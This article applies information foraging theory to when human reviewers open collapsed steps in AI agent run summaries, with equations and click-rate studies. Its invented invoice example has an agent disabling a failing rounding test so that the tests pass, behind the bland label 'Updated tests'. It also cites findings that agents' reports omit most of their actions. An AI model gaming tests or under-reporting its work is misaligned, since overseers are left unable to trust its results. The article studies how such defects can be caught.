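# Information scent in collapsed summaries of AI agent runs: when reviewers open a step and when they stop at the top level

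## What a collapsed summary asks a reviewer to decide

A collapsed summary is a short list of one-line labels that stands in for the full record of what an AI agent did. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It reads and edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. An agent run is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final result. The trace is the complete record of that run, including the actions, the output of each tool and any reasoning the agent wrote down. The reviewer is the person who has to accept, correct or reject the work when the run ends, and who often sees the summary first.

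Each label stands for a step, a group of actions shown as one item. Reviewers can click the label or press a key to open the step and see its details. The top level is what they see before opening anything. An error inside a step that nobody opens goes through with the rest of the work, so it matters when reviewers open a step and when they stop at the top level.

### Why summaries collapse steps

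Reviewers rely on collapsed summaries because agents do so much work. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that the average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. Most stretches of unattended work are short, with a median of about 45 seconds in company figures reported by the news site The Decoder. But the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Agents also take on large jobs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which means someone still has to identify the 54% they don't finish.

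*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counts 355,942 tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions, an average of about 61 per session. A long run can go well into the hundreds. The raw record is also unpleasant to read. *AgentStepper* (2026), a paper on a debugger for software agents, describes it as one unbroken series of prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) says that agents run in a terminal present reasoning, logs and proposed actions in a single stream, where users have trouble picking out what needs review. Several groups have built tools to make traces easier to read. *AgentGUI* (2026) lists some of them, including one that draws a live session as a branching graph.

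The debugger in *AgentStepper* uses a language model to condense each event into one sentence. Claude Code adopted a terser label in early 2026, when an update replaced the names of the files the agent had read with a count, "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)", as quoted in Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Claude Code Update Hides File Access Details, Drawing Developer Criticism*. Developers objected that they needed to know which files. A user of Cursor, a rival coding agent, made a similar complaint in a forum request, *Option to disable stdout folding in Cursor Agent CLI*, because the program hides the output of every command until the user presses a key. Another user, who had caught the agent in many mistakes, threatened to quit over it. These complaints come from people who do look at the hidden details, so they don't show how many users would never press the key.

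A reviewer can still open a collapsed step, whereas the final message an agent writes about its own work omits most steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only coding-agent sessions. In these, the final message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model, used as a proxy for a human reader, could recover roughly a fifth of the log from that message alone. Neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction, so a reviewer could not have told a bad run from a good one by how much its report covered.

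In principle, a collapsed summary is more useful to a reviewer than a final message because the reviewer can see the missing actions with one click, but this helps only if the reviewer clicks.

### Twelve labels and ten minutes

The following example is invented. A company asks an agent to move its invoice service to new tax rates. The agent takes 140 actions, and the summary shows them as twelve labels:

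1. Read the invoice code
2. Located the tax settings
3. Looked up the new rates
4. Drafted a plan
5. Added the new rate table
6. Changed the tax calculation
7. Updated the invoice template
8. Updated tests
9. Ran tests: all passed
10. Updated the documentation
11. Removed temporary files
12. Prepared the change for release

The problem is in step 8, where the agent changed the tests, small programs that check whether the service still gives the right answers. Several tests had the old tax amounts written into them, and the agent correctly updated those. Another test, which checks how the service rounds tax to the nearest cent, kept failing under the new rates, and the agent switched it off. Step 9 then passed because that test no longer ran. This is a silent defect, because the run ends with no failed checks or warnings even though some invoices may now be a cent out. "Updated tests" is accurate,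 but nothing at the top level points to the defect.

The reviewer has ten minutes, and opening and reading a step takes 90 seconds. Reading all twelve steps would take eighteen minutes. The reviewer can read at most six, which leaves one minute to read the labels and reach a verdict. At least half the steps therefore stay closed, and a reviewer who picked six at random would miss step 8 half the time.

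At each label, the reviewer can open the step, move on to the next label, or stop and approve the whole run. Opening the step takes 90 seconds. Moving on takes almost no time, and the reviewer can still go back. Approving the run saves all the remaining time, but any steps still unread will not be reviewed. A reviewer who moves from step 8 to step 9 has decided to skip step 8 on the basis of a two-word label, though few would describe this as a decision.

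### Animals, food and web pages

Information foraging theory describes how people choose what to read when they don't have time to read everything. Pirolli and Card (1995) first set it out in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, and Pirolli and Card (1999) developed it at length in *Information foraging*. They adapted it from optimal foraging theory in biology, which explains how animals get the most energy for the time they spend finding and eating food. The 1995 paper compares someone searching a database to a wolf hunting prey, and someone who sets up a filter for relevant items to a spider that builds a web and waits. In both cases the forager weighs an item's value against the time it takes to get, which the theory's equations express as value gained per unit of time.

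Pirolli and Card (1995) hold that the value of a piece of information depends on the larger task the reader is trying to get done. A reviewer's task is to reach a verdict, so the detail inside step 8 is worth 90 seconds only if it might change that verdict from "accept" to "correct" or "reject", no matter how interesting the step is or how much work the agent put into it.

The theory has three parts, the first of which concerns patches. Food is found in clusters, and so is information, in libraries, folders and websites. Each cluster is a patch that takes time to enter and exploit, and the forager has to judge when to leave it. The rule from biology is to leave when the current patch yields less per minute than the average across all available patches, including the time spent moving between them. In a collapsed summary, the contents of each step are a patch. A reviewer who opens step 8 and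 finds corrected tax amounts in the first five edits may well leave before the sixth, which turns off the rounding test.

Diet is the choice of which kinds of item to pursue. A predator that chases every rabbit it meets may lose the time it needs to catch a deer. Pirolli and Card rank kinds of item by value gained per unit of handling time, and include a lower-ranked kind only if its value per unit of time at least matches the average for the better kinds. In their example, a person should ignore junk mail if reading it yields too little, whether two pieces arrive or two hundred. This is slightly alarming when applied to a summary because, under the theory, a reviewer who has come to see housekeeping on tests as a poor use of time will leave every such step closed, however many the run contains.

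Both choices require the forager to estimate what is inside something they have not yet entered. That estimate is information scent, which Card, Pirolli and colleagues (2001) define in *Information Scent as a Driver of Web Behavior Graphs* as the imperfect perception of a source's value, cost or access path, formed from nearby cues. Someone who has just moved house might look for the corkscrew among taped boxes. The label "Kitchen" gives a strong scent, "Misc." a weak one and "Winter coats" almost none, so that person opens "Kitchen" first and may never open "Winter coats", even if the corkscrew is in a coat pocket. The label is the cue, and the scent is what the person infers from it, which can be wrong.

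The 2001 paper tested the idea on people using the web. Fourteen members of the Stanford University community worked through search tasks, such as finding posters from the film *Antz*, while the researchers recorded their clicks, eye movements and spoken thoughts. Independent judges scored the pages from 0 to 3 for how likely their links were to lead to the answer. Scent was high when people arrived at a site, and when it fell they left for another site or a search engine. The detailed analysis covers only four participants on two tasks, and the plot of falling scent is based on nine sequences of page visits, so the study carefully illustrates the theory more than it proves it. In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) cite a good deal of later work on web browsing and professional search that fits the theory.

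Azzopardi and Roegiest doubt that the foraging model will continue to fit. They argue that people who use generative AI have begun to grow information instead of gathering it. In their metaphor, people plant a prompt, prune the output and harvest the result. This describes the person who writes the agent's instruction fairly well, but it fits the reviewer much less well. The metaphor also includes weeding, which means removing errors and fabrications, but a reviewer has to find an error before removing it. When a trace has 140 actions behind twelve closed labels, that search is still foraging.

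### Good enough

Reviewers can do all this without formal calculation. The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, that living things adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, optimise. To satisfice is to take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Someone renting a flat satisfices by taking the first place with two bedrooms and a tolerable commute. The standard for "good enough" tends to rise after success and fall after failure.

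Pirolli and Card saw no conflict between Simon's view and their own. They wrote that people lack perfect information and endless time, and that satisficing can often be treated as optimising within those limits. This is less reassuring for a reviewer than for someone looking for a flat, because the reviewer is deciding whether to approve the run and applies their standard only to what they have seen. Twelve sensible labels, including one for all the tests passing, can meet a reasonable person's standard before they have opened a single step.

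### Searching for something that may not be there

A person looking for *Antz* posters knows what they want and can scan a page for the word. Participants in the study by Card and colleagues made remarks such as "But there's nothing on Antz" and moved on. The reviewer of the invoice run has no such word to look for, because they don't know what is wrong, or whether anything is. An agent's labels describe what it did, without identifying errors, so "Updated tests" gives little hint that a test was wrongly disabled. Naming the disabled test in the label would strengthen the scent.

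A successful search ends with the find, but a review that turns up nothing ends only when the reviewer has had enough. Psychologists who study visual search call this point the quitting threshold. In the standard models, people answer "not there" when they reach it before finding a target, as Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) explain in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, a review of visual search research, illustrates the trade-off with lost car keys, where leaving the room early saves time but risks leaving the keys behind. The reviewer is at a further disadvantage because, unlike the owner of the keys, they don't know whether there is anything to find.

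Searchers in a laboratory can learn where to set the threshold because the experimenter tells them when they have missed something. Becker and colleagues point out that such feedback is often impossible outside the laboratory, where people may know only about the targets they found. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, describes the same problem among military intelligence analysts, who rarely learn how well they did because the outcome becomes clear only long afterwards. The invoice reviewer is in the same position. If a customer's accountant notices a stray cent in March, the complaint will probably go to the billing department, and nobody will connect it with a label the reviewer passed over in December.

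A lack of feedback can also reinforce a reviewer's mistaken expectations. *Great expectations*, a study of search without feedback, describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in which the searcher's first expectations shape the search, and the results then strengthen those expectations. A reviewer who expects clean runs opens few steps, finds few problems, and has what looks like good evidence that the runs are clean.

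## Calculating when a step is worth opening

A reviewer with ten minutes may be right to leave most steps closed if most of them are sound and each takes 90 seconds to read. Whether a step is worth opening depends on how much useful information it is likely to provide for the time it takes to read, and foraging theory has equations for calculating this.

### Gain per minute

Pirolli and Card start from Holling's disc equation, which biologists use for animals looking for food:

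R = U / (Ts + Th)

R is the rate of gain. U is the net amount gained, measured in energy for an animal and useful information for a reader. Ts is the time spent searching, and Th is the time spent exploiting what the search finds, which biologists call handling time. In the invoice run, Ts is the minute spent reading labels and reaching a verdict, and Th is the nine minutes spent inside opened steps.

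The rule for when to leave a patch is Charnov's marginal value theorem. If g(t) is the total gained after t minutes in the patch, and g′(t) is the rate at which gain is still arriving, the forager should leave at the time t* when

g′(t*) = R*

where R* is the best average rate the forager can achieve across the whole environment, including travel. It follows that foragers should stay longer in each patch when patches are farther apart, and leave sooner when the environment as a whole gets richer. In a summary, a step that takes several clicks or a slow page load to open is a distant patch.

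The shape of g also affects when a reader leaves. Pirolli and Card studied Scatter/Gather, an experimental browser that sorted documents into clusters and listed the titles in each. Relevant and irrelevant titles came in random order, so people reading down a list found relevant ones at a steady rate and had no reason to leave before the end. Pirolli and Card recommended putting the most relevant titles first. The gain would then come early and tail off, so people would gain more per minute and leave sooner. A designer can order the contents of an opened step the same way. Step 8 of the invoice run lists its edits in the order the agent made them, with the disabled test sixth. If that edit came first, a reader would see it within seconds.

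The diet rule can be written in the same terms. If each type of item has a gain, e, and a handling time, h, the forager ranks the types by e / h and adds the next one only if

e / h ≥ R, where R is the rate from all the higher-ranked types together.

The forager should therefore take a given type of item either every time or never. Suppose steps that change tests return $9 per minute of reading and steps that tidy files return $1. As long as test steps keep the reviewer's overall rate above $1 per minute, the reviewer should never open a tidying step.

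Animals follow these equations only loosely. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports a tabulation of 125 studies that found just 11 unambiguous numerical fits, though most of the studies had not set out to test exact numbers. Two broad trends held up well. Almost everywhere researchers have looked, animals stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away. They also favour the prey that yields most for the time it takes. The all-or-nothing prediction has failed consistently, and Stephens notes that it disappears from the mathematics once the model allows a little variation in choice. The equations therefore predict which way behaviour will shift when the time or effort required changes better than they predict how many seconds anyone will spend.

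### From a label to a click

The basic models assume a completely informed forager, who recognises each type of item on sight and knows what it is worth, but a reviewer has only a label to judge by. *SNIF-ACT* (Fu and Pirolli, 2007) describes a computer simulation of a web user in much the same position, who has only the link text.

The simulation gives each link a scent score. It compares every word in the link with every word in the user's goal, and adds up the strength of the associations. These come from how often two words appear near each other in large collections of text, so "patient" scores well for someone seeking medical information. Each word also gets less attention as the link gets longer, and beyond about 20 words the total hardly changes. The scores then become probabilities:

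Pr(i) = exp(Si / τ) / [exp(S1 / τ) + … + exp(Sm / τ)]

Pr(i) is the chance of choosing link i, Si is its scent, m is the number of competing links, exp is the exponential function, and τ is noise. When τ is small, users nearly always choose the link with the strongest scent, and as τ grows, their choice gets closer to random. Fu and Pirolli set τ at 1.

The chance that a reviewer chooses a link therefore depends on the scent of the other links too. Suppose eleven of the invoice labels have an invented scent score of 1 and "Updated tests" has a score of 2. A reviewer about to open one step would choose "Updated tests" 20% of the time. If that label instead read "Switched off the rounding test" and scored 4, the reviewer would choose it 65% of the time.

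The first version of the simulation weighed every link on the page before choosing. In the second, the simulated user reads from the top, and after each link three actions compete. Each has a utility, meaning a score for how attractive it is at that moment:

- Read the next link: (V + S) / (1 + N)
- Click the best link so far: (V + Sbest) / (1 + k + N)
- Go back: average scent of earlier pages − average scent of the links read on this page − cost of going back

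V is the action's previous utility, S is the scent of the link just read, Sbest is the highest scent so far, and N is the number of links read. The constant k, set at 5, makes clicking less likely at the start. The penalty for going back is also 5. The choice equation turns the utilities of reading on, clicking and going back into probabilities. In Fu and Pirolli's worked example, earlier pages had an average scent of 10, and the scent of links on the current page falls from 10 to 2 over the first five links and stays at 2. After four links, clicking the best one is more likely than reading on, and after eight, going back is more likely than either.

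Fu and Pirolli compared the simulation with 74 people, who produced 590 usable sessions on Yahoo's help pages and a company intranet. It accounted for 91% of the variation in how often people chose each link on the Yahoo site and 69% on the intranet, compared with 62% and 35% for the earlier version. A model that relied mainly on a link's position did even worse. The simulation also accounted for 80% and 73% of the variation in when people went back. These results exclude rarely visited pages and sessions in which people used the site's search box, but they are still good evidence that people choose by scent and take a reasonably good link near the top instead of reading to the bottom.

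In a collapsed summary, the equivalent of going back is approving the run, which may feel easier because one click finishes the review. Step 8 also comes after seven unremarkable labels, which would have reduced the simulated user's interest in reading on.

SNIF-ACT scores how closely a link matches a known goal. But a reviewer doesn't know what the defect is, so they need to estimate the chance that something inside a collapsed step is wrong.

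### The break-even probability

The rule below adapts the diet rule to review. It does not appear in Pirolli and Card or in Fu and Pirolli. Open a step if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the step contains a problem, given its label, and d is the chance that the reviewer will spot the problem after opening the step. L is the loss avoided by spotting it. The left side is the gain in the diet rule, and c is the time taken to open and read the step multiplied by what the reviewer's time is worth elsewhere.

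For step 8 of the invoice run, suppose p is 2%, d is 0.7 and L is $500. Reading the step takes 90 seconds, so at $120 an hour c is $3. The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.7 × $500, or $7, so the step is worth opening. The break-even probability, the value of p at which the expected gain equals c, is c / (d × L) = $3 / $350, or about 0.86%. A reviewer who thinks that fewer than one such step in 117 has a problem should leave the step closed.

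The break-even point moves a good deal when a designer or the situation changes one of the other numbers:

| Situation | c | d | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice example | $3 | 0.7 | $500 | 0.86% |
| Detail readable in 30 seconds | $1 | 0.7 | $500 | 0.29% |
| Problem much easier to spot | $3 | 0.95 | $500 | 0.63% |
| Loss ten times larger | $3 | 0.7 | $5,000 | 0.09% |

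*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a very similar expression for a worker who checks an AI's output. It multiplies the chance that the AI is wrong by the chance of detecting the error and by what the worker gains from correcting it, then subtracts the cost of checking. The paper calculates L more carefully, allowing for the cost of redoing the work and the chance that the second attempt fails. If the invoice error would cost $500, but a repair costs $120 and works nine times in ten, L is only $330 (0.9 × $500 − $120). The break-even probability rises to 1.3%, and the step is still worth opening.

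A label affects this calculation by changing p. Suppose step 8 were labeled "Updated tests; all original checks still active", and labels like that were four times as likely on sound steps as on bad ones. Reading the label would change the odds of a problem from 2:98 to 2:392, which puts p at about 0.5%. Opening the step would then be worth about $1.78, less than the $3 it costs, so the reviewer would be right to leave it closed and save 90 seconds.

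Now suppose the agent attaches the same words to every step that touches tests, whether or not it has switched any off. The label is then just as common on bad steps as on sound ones, so p is still 2%. A reviewer who is wrongly reassured by the label skips a step worth $7 to save $3. Both reviewers see the same words and can't tell from the screen which situation they are in. A later section explains how labels come to mislead.

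p can also change during a review, since a defect in step 5 is a reason to trust the remaining steps less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check analyses written by AI. The analysts began by asking what the tool had done, and asked whether the results made sense once something looked off. Reviewers can learn what the tool did fairly well from a list of step labels, but they may find nothing at the top level that prompts them to ask whether the results make sense.

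### When there isn't time for every step

At 2% each, all twelve steps in the invoice run pass the test, but the reviewer has time to open only six. The reviewer needs to rank the steps, because each one has to be worth more than whatever else they could open in the same 90 seconds.

Reviewers can't rank steps by uninformative labels. Suppose exactly one of the twelve steps is bad, and a reviewer who opens it spots the problem 70% of the time. A reviewer who opens six steps at random has a 50% chance of including the bad one, and so a 35% chance of finding the problem. Opening only two lowers that chance to about 12%. If better labels narrowed the search to three steps that included the bad one, a reviewer who opened all three would have a 70% chance of finding the problem, in half the time it takes to read six.

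The reviewer could also read more steps for less time each. This is better under Charnov's theorem if most of the gain comes early. Suppose the chance of spotting a problem after t seconds is 1 − exp(−t / 75), which gives 70% at 90 seconds and 45% at 45 seconds. Spending 45 seconds on each of the twelve steps would then find the bad one 45% of the time, compared with 35% for six full readings. But if the chance rises in a straight line, the two plans do equally well. If the reader needs the first 45 seconds just to work out what the step is about, skimming finds almost nothing. A designer would need to know which of these curves is most accurate before advising reviewers to skim.

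### Cheap checks and expensive mistakes

If people even roughly follow this rule, they should check more when checking is easy and when mistakes have worse consequences for them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested both predictions in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

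In the first study, some people saw only the AI's suggested exit, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. A wrong path always went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake. The drawn path made no clear difference on small or medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50 and hard to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers.

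The second study gave people the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The information was the same but took more work to check, and it reduced overreliance no more than showing the exit alone. In the third study, the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it broke through a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though it was shown to only 15 people.

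The 114 participants in the fourth study earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. The study also repeated the comparison on large mazes, and the drawn path helped again.

That replication came from the same team, using the same kind of maze. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the finding to people who skim a coding agent's changes, but does not retest it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts the reasoning about costs and benefits, but argues that limitations prevent it from generalising to human-AI collaboration. Unlike a collapsed summary, the mazes showed the path on the screen from the start, so participants had to decide only whether to trace it, not whether to reveal it. The studies support the idea that c and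 L affect how much people check, but they provide little evidence about how people estimate p from a label.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) provides some evidence that a good cue can direct checking towards errors, although many errors still go unchecked. In its experiment, people made decisions with help from a language model and could check its answers online. When the display gave no sign of the model's uncertainty, people checked right and wrong answers at similar rates. When it showed uncertainty about the answer as a whole, they reported searching the web for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made no significant difference.

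### How people depart from the theorem

In *Fishing for the Right Words*, Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) tested how closely people follow the marginal value theorem. They gave 60 German speakers strings of nine letters and paid them 20 cents for each German noun they made. Participants could switch to a new string at any time, but had to wait 25 seconds for it to appear. Each string was a patch, and words became harder to find the longer someone stayed.

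People stayed too long on each letter string. If they had left after 70% of the time they spent, they would have found words about 10% faster, and 50 of the 60 participants would have done better. They relied on rules of thumb, becoming more likely to leave the longer they went without finding a word. They also used scent, giving up sooner on strings made of uncommon letters. The theory predicts different leaving rules for a set of similar strings and a mixture of rich and poor ones, but Wilke and colleagues found little sign that people adjusted.

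If reviewers overstay by the same margin, they will spend about 129 seconds on a step that needs 90. They can then finish four steps in nine minutes instead of six. If the extra reading finds nothing, the chance of catching the one bad step falls from 35% to 23%.

But reviewers might leave too early instead. In the word puzzle, people were more inclined to stay after each success and to leave after a long gap. A reviewer has no successes until a problem turns up, so one with the same habit could close step 8 before reaching the sixth edit. The experiment is good evidence that people use rough rules to decide when to leave, but it doesn't show whether those rules will make a reviewer leave too early or too late.

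### Losses that fall on someone else

In the invoice example, the company loses the $500. The reviewer may lose some standing if anyone traces the error back, but spends 90 seconds of their own time on the check. Suppose the reviewer feels only a tenth of the loss but the full cost of the time. Opening step 8 is then worth 70 cents to the reviewer and still costs $3, and the break-even probability rises from 0.86% to 8.6%. A reviewer who is neither lazy nor bad at arithmetic would therefore leave the step closed.

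Huang and colleagues model this gap. In their model, the worker chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check, while the institution has a separate stake in the result. In their example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution. They show that a perfectly rational worker can check less than is good for the institution, and that small changes in ability can produce sudden changes in behaviour. This is a mathematical result about ideal workers, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is.

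They find that a better AI can make some workers' output worse, and the break-even rule shows how. Suppose an agent improves, so that 0.8% of its steps contain a problem instead of 1%. At 1%, opening each step is worth $3.50, so a reviewer with enough time reads them all and misses 30% of the problems, leaving about 0.3% of steps with an undetected problem. At 0.8%, opening a step is worth $2.80, which is below the break-even point, so the reviewer stops reading and the share of steps with an undetected problem rises to 0.8%.

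The bonus in the maze study suggests that giving the reviewer a larger share of the loss would help. Making steps quicker to read also helps, even if the reviewer cares no more than before.

### Numbers a reviewer can't learn

Reviewers rarely get the feedback they would need to correct a wrong value of p, while participants in the experiments got more. In the word puzzle, a green circle appeared after every correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants feedback while they practised with the AI, but not afterwards.

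Even reviewers who open every step learn slowly how reliable the agent is. With p at 2% and d at 0.7, someone who opens 100 steps has a 24% chance of finding no problems, and could reasonably conclude that the agent is more reliable than it is. Estimating p and d well takes deliberate testing, which a later section covers.

The difficulty is greatest when losses are rare and very large. Stephens criticises the basic foraging models for considering only averages. In one of his examples, two food sources both yield 10 joules a minute on average, but one varies a hundred times as much as the other. Maximising the average rate gives no reason to prefer either, but real animals do have preferences. Yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, chose the steady option when they were getting enough food and the variable one when they weren't. They may have been minimising the risk of running short.

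The break-even rule has the same weakness. A 2% chance of losing $500 and a 0.01% chance of losing $100,000 both make a step worth $7 to open, if d is 0.7. If a company leaves 1,000 steps of the first kind closed, it can expect to lose about $10,000, give or take a few thousand. With 1,000 steps of the second kind, the average loss is the same, but the company has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing at least $100,000, which could put a small firm out of business. A small firm therefore has good reason to open those steps even when the expected gain is below $3. It would also struggle to estimate p from experience, because almost every step its reviewers open will be sound whether the true chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Opening a step is worth $7 at the first rate and $70 at the second.

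## How often people open hidden material

A reviewer who followed the break-even rule would leave many steps closed, so a low opening rate isn't a fault in itself. But a designer who puts something important behind a click needs to know how many people will click. Published rates run from under 1% to 88%. Much of that range comes from differences in what people could open and in which denominator the researchers used.

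An opening rate can be the share of runs in which someone opens a collapsed item, the share of steps that are opened, or the share of people who open one. Suppose reviewers check 100 runs, each with twelve steps and a defect in step 8. They open at least one step in 40 of the runs and 90 steps in all, including step 8 in six runs. The opening rate is 40% of runs, 7.5% of steps, or 6% of steps with a defect. All three figures are correct, but a manager who hears only "40%" would probably not guess that reviewers left 94 of the 100 defective steps unopened.

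### Reports with one line per section

The closest published match to a collapsed run summary is ScholarQA, a tool in Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant. ScholarQA answers a question with a report whose sections start collapsed, showing only a title and a one-sentence summary. Clicking a section reveals its full text, where citations open cards with supporting passages from the cited paper. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses Asta's logs from February to August 2025. They cover 258,935 queries, including those to PaperFinder, Asta's tool for finding papers.

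Opening a section was the most common thing people did with a ScholarQA report, while they followed a link to a cited paper in only about 5% of reports. This is unsurprising, since they had waited about two minutes for the report and nearly all of it was inside the sections. An agent run's finished work, however, exists whether or not a reviewer opens a step. The Asta data are therefore a better guide to which items people open, and in what order, than to how often a reviewer will open anything.

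People skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened the second section most often. Each section after that was opened less often than the one before it. Most people moved through the report in order, but in 52.4% of reports they jumped at least once, and they often came back to the introduction from later sections. Both percentages probably leave out reports in which nobody opened anything. Skipping the introduction makes sense under foraging theory, because readers can guess what an introduction to their own topic will say. A reviewer may well skip a step labeled "Read the invoice code" for the same reason.

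The last section people opened was usually between the second and the fifth. Some reports may have had no more sections to open, but the pattern still suggests that reviewers might miss a defect in step 8 of a twelve-step run. Haddad and colleagues have released the section titles and the time of every opening, so a designer could calculate an opening rate for each position or check which kinds of title people open.

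Some people closed a section and then reopened it. The researchers suspect these readers wanted to reread the one-sentence summary, which disappears while the section is open. Keeping the summary on screen above the detail would let reviewers reread it without closing the step. Repeat openings also inflate click counts, so an opening rate should count each opened step only once per review.

Half of ScholarQA's users went back to an earlier report, typically about four hours later. If reviewers also return to a run hours later and open more steps, an open rate based only on the first sitting will be too low.

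With experience, people clicked more in one tool and less in another. Between their first and fourth queries, ScholarQA users became 27% more likely to click on the evidence behind a claim. Haddad and colleagues think users had discovered that they could check claims this way, though some of the rise could come from less interested people dropping out. Over the same period, PaperFinder users became 24% less likely to follow a link to a paper, apparently because they already had enough information from the list of results. Practice seems to teach people how useful clicking is in a particular tool, so designers can't assume that new reviewers who open very little will open more with experience.

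Haddad and colleagues had a language model grade about 10,000 ScholarQA reports. People followed links in 5.5% of the reports it graded as good and 3.9% of those it graded as poor. The difference is small, and the model agreed with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only about three-quarters of the time. Users can abandon a poor report and go elsewhere, and those who got poor reports were also less likely to use Asta again. Reviewers, however, need to look harder when the work is bad, so the same pattern among them would make clicks an unreliable way to catch errors.

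### Sources behind an AI answer

Google's AI Overviews place a short AI-written answer above the ordinary search results, with links to its sources. Like someone reviewing an agent run, the reader can accept a plausible summary or click to see what it is based on.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. People clicked a source cited in an AI overview on about 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with an overview (26% of visits, compared with 16%). The typical overview was 67 words long.

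The 1% is a rough figure. Pew's researchers reran every search in April to find out which links each page had shown, and some pages will have changed by then. They also counted only the first three sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the same data, points out that a phone might show no sources until the user tapped "Show more". These gaps would make the rate too low. But when a link appeared both in the overview and in the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the overview, which could make the rate too high.

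Searches that produce an overview also tend to differ from those that don't. Google produced one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for 8% of searches of one or two words. Chapekis and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 91,121 visits to search pages, allowing for the wording of the search and each person's habits. For short keyword searches, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when there was an overview.

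In the model, someone one standard deviation more inclined to click than average also had about five times the odds of clicking a result, a bigger difference than the overview made. If reviewers vary this much, a team's average opening rate could come from one person who opens nearly everything and several who open almost nothing. A designer should look at each reviewer's rate before blaming the summary.

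Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to test whether overviews reduce clicking, which Pew's observational data can't prove. They recruited 1,065 US desktop users in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. The share of these searches with no such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected.

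Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Removing overviews that Google had placed lower down made no difference, although Google may position them differently for different kinds of search. Overviews reduced clicks by about 0.28 per search among people who were comfortable with AI tools and by 0.15 among everyone else. At the end, the two groups gave the same ratings for satisfaction and ease of finding information.

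In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that sources cited inside overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If they mean clicks to outside sites from pages with an overview, that is roughly three clicks per 100 searches.

With an overview on the page, Pew's panel clicked a result on 8% of visits, while Agarwal and Sen's participants clicked through to an outside site on 28% of searches. Pew's panel was broadly representative, whereas Agarwal and Sen studied active desktop users who take part in online research. The studies also counted clicks differently. Pew recorded a single next action for each visit to a results page, and one search can involve several visits. Agarwal and Sen recorded every click that followed a search. A designer who compared a product's logs with the wrong study could be off by a factor of three.

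UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a more recent figure from an analysis by the company SparkToro. As many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. This figure covers all searches, whether or not they produced an overview.

### When people open more

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment that The Washington Post ran on 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. Some readers who searched the newspaper's archive saw only a list of articles, while others also saw an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles. Readers in the second group opened a cited article straight after 14.3% of searches, and at least 23% of these readers opened one at some point.

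The 14.3% is higher than Pew's 1% partly because Lee and colleagues counted an article as cited if the AI answer mentioned it, even if the reader reached it through the ordinary list. The reader's purpose probably matters more, since someone who searches a newspaper's archive usually wants something to read, and an answer can only partly replace that. The AI answer didn't make readers more likely to leave, as about 21% of searches ended the session in both groups, but readers who saw answers searched again more often.

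The highest rate comes from Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, which recorded the screens of 70 people as they carried out eight set searches in 2025. When Google cut an overview short, 88% of the participants clicked "show more". Search-marketing consultants ran the study with sponsors who sell related services, and people who know they are being recorded may be more thorough than usual. Even so, 88% is believable for this kind of opening, because the participants had already started reading an answer they wanted and could see the rest in the same place with one click.

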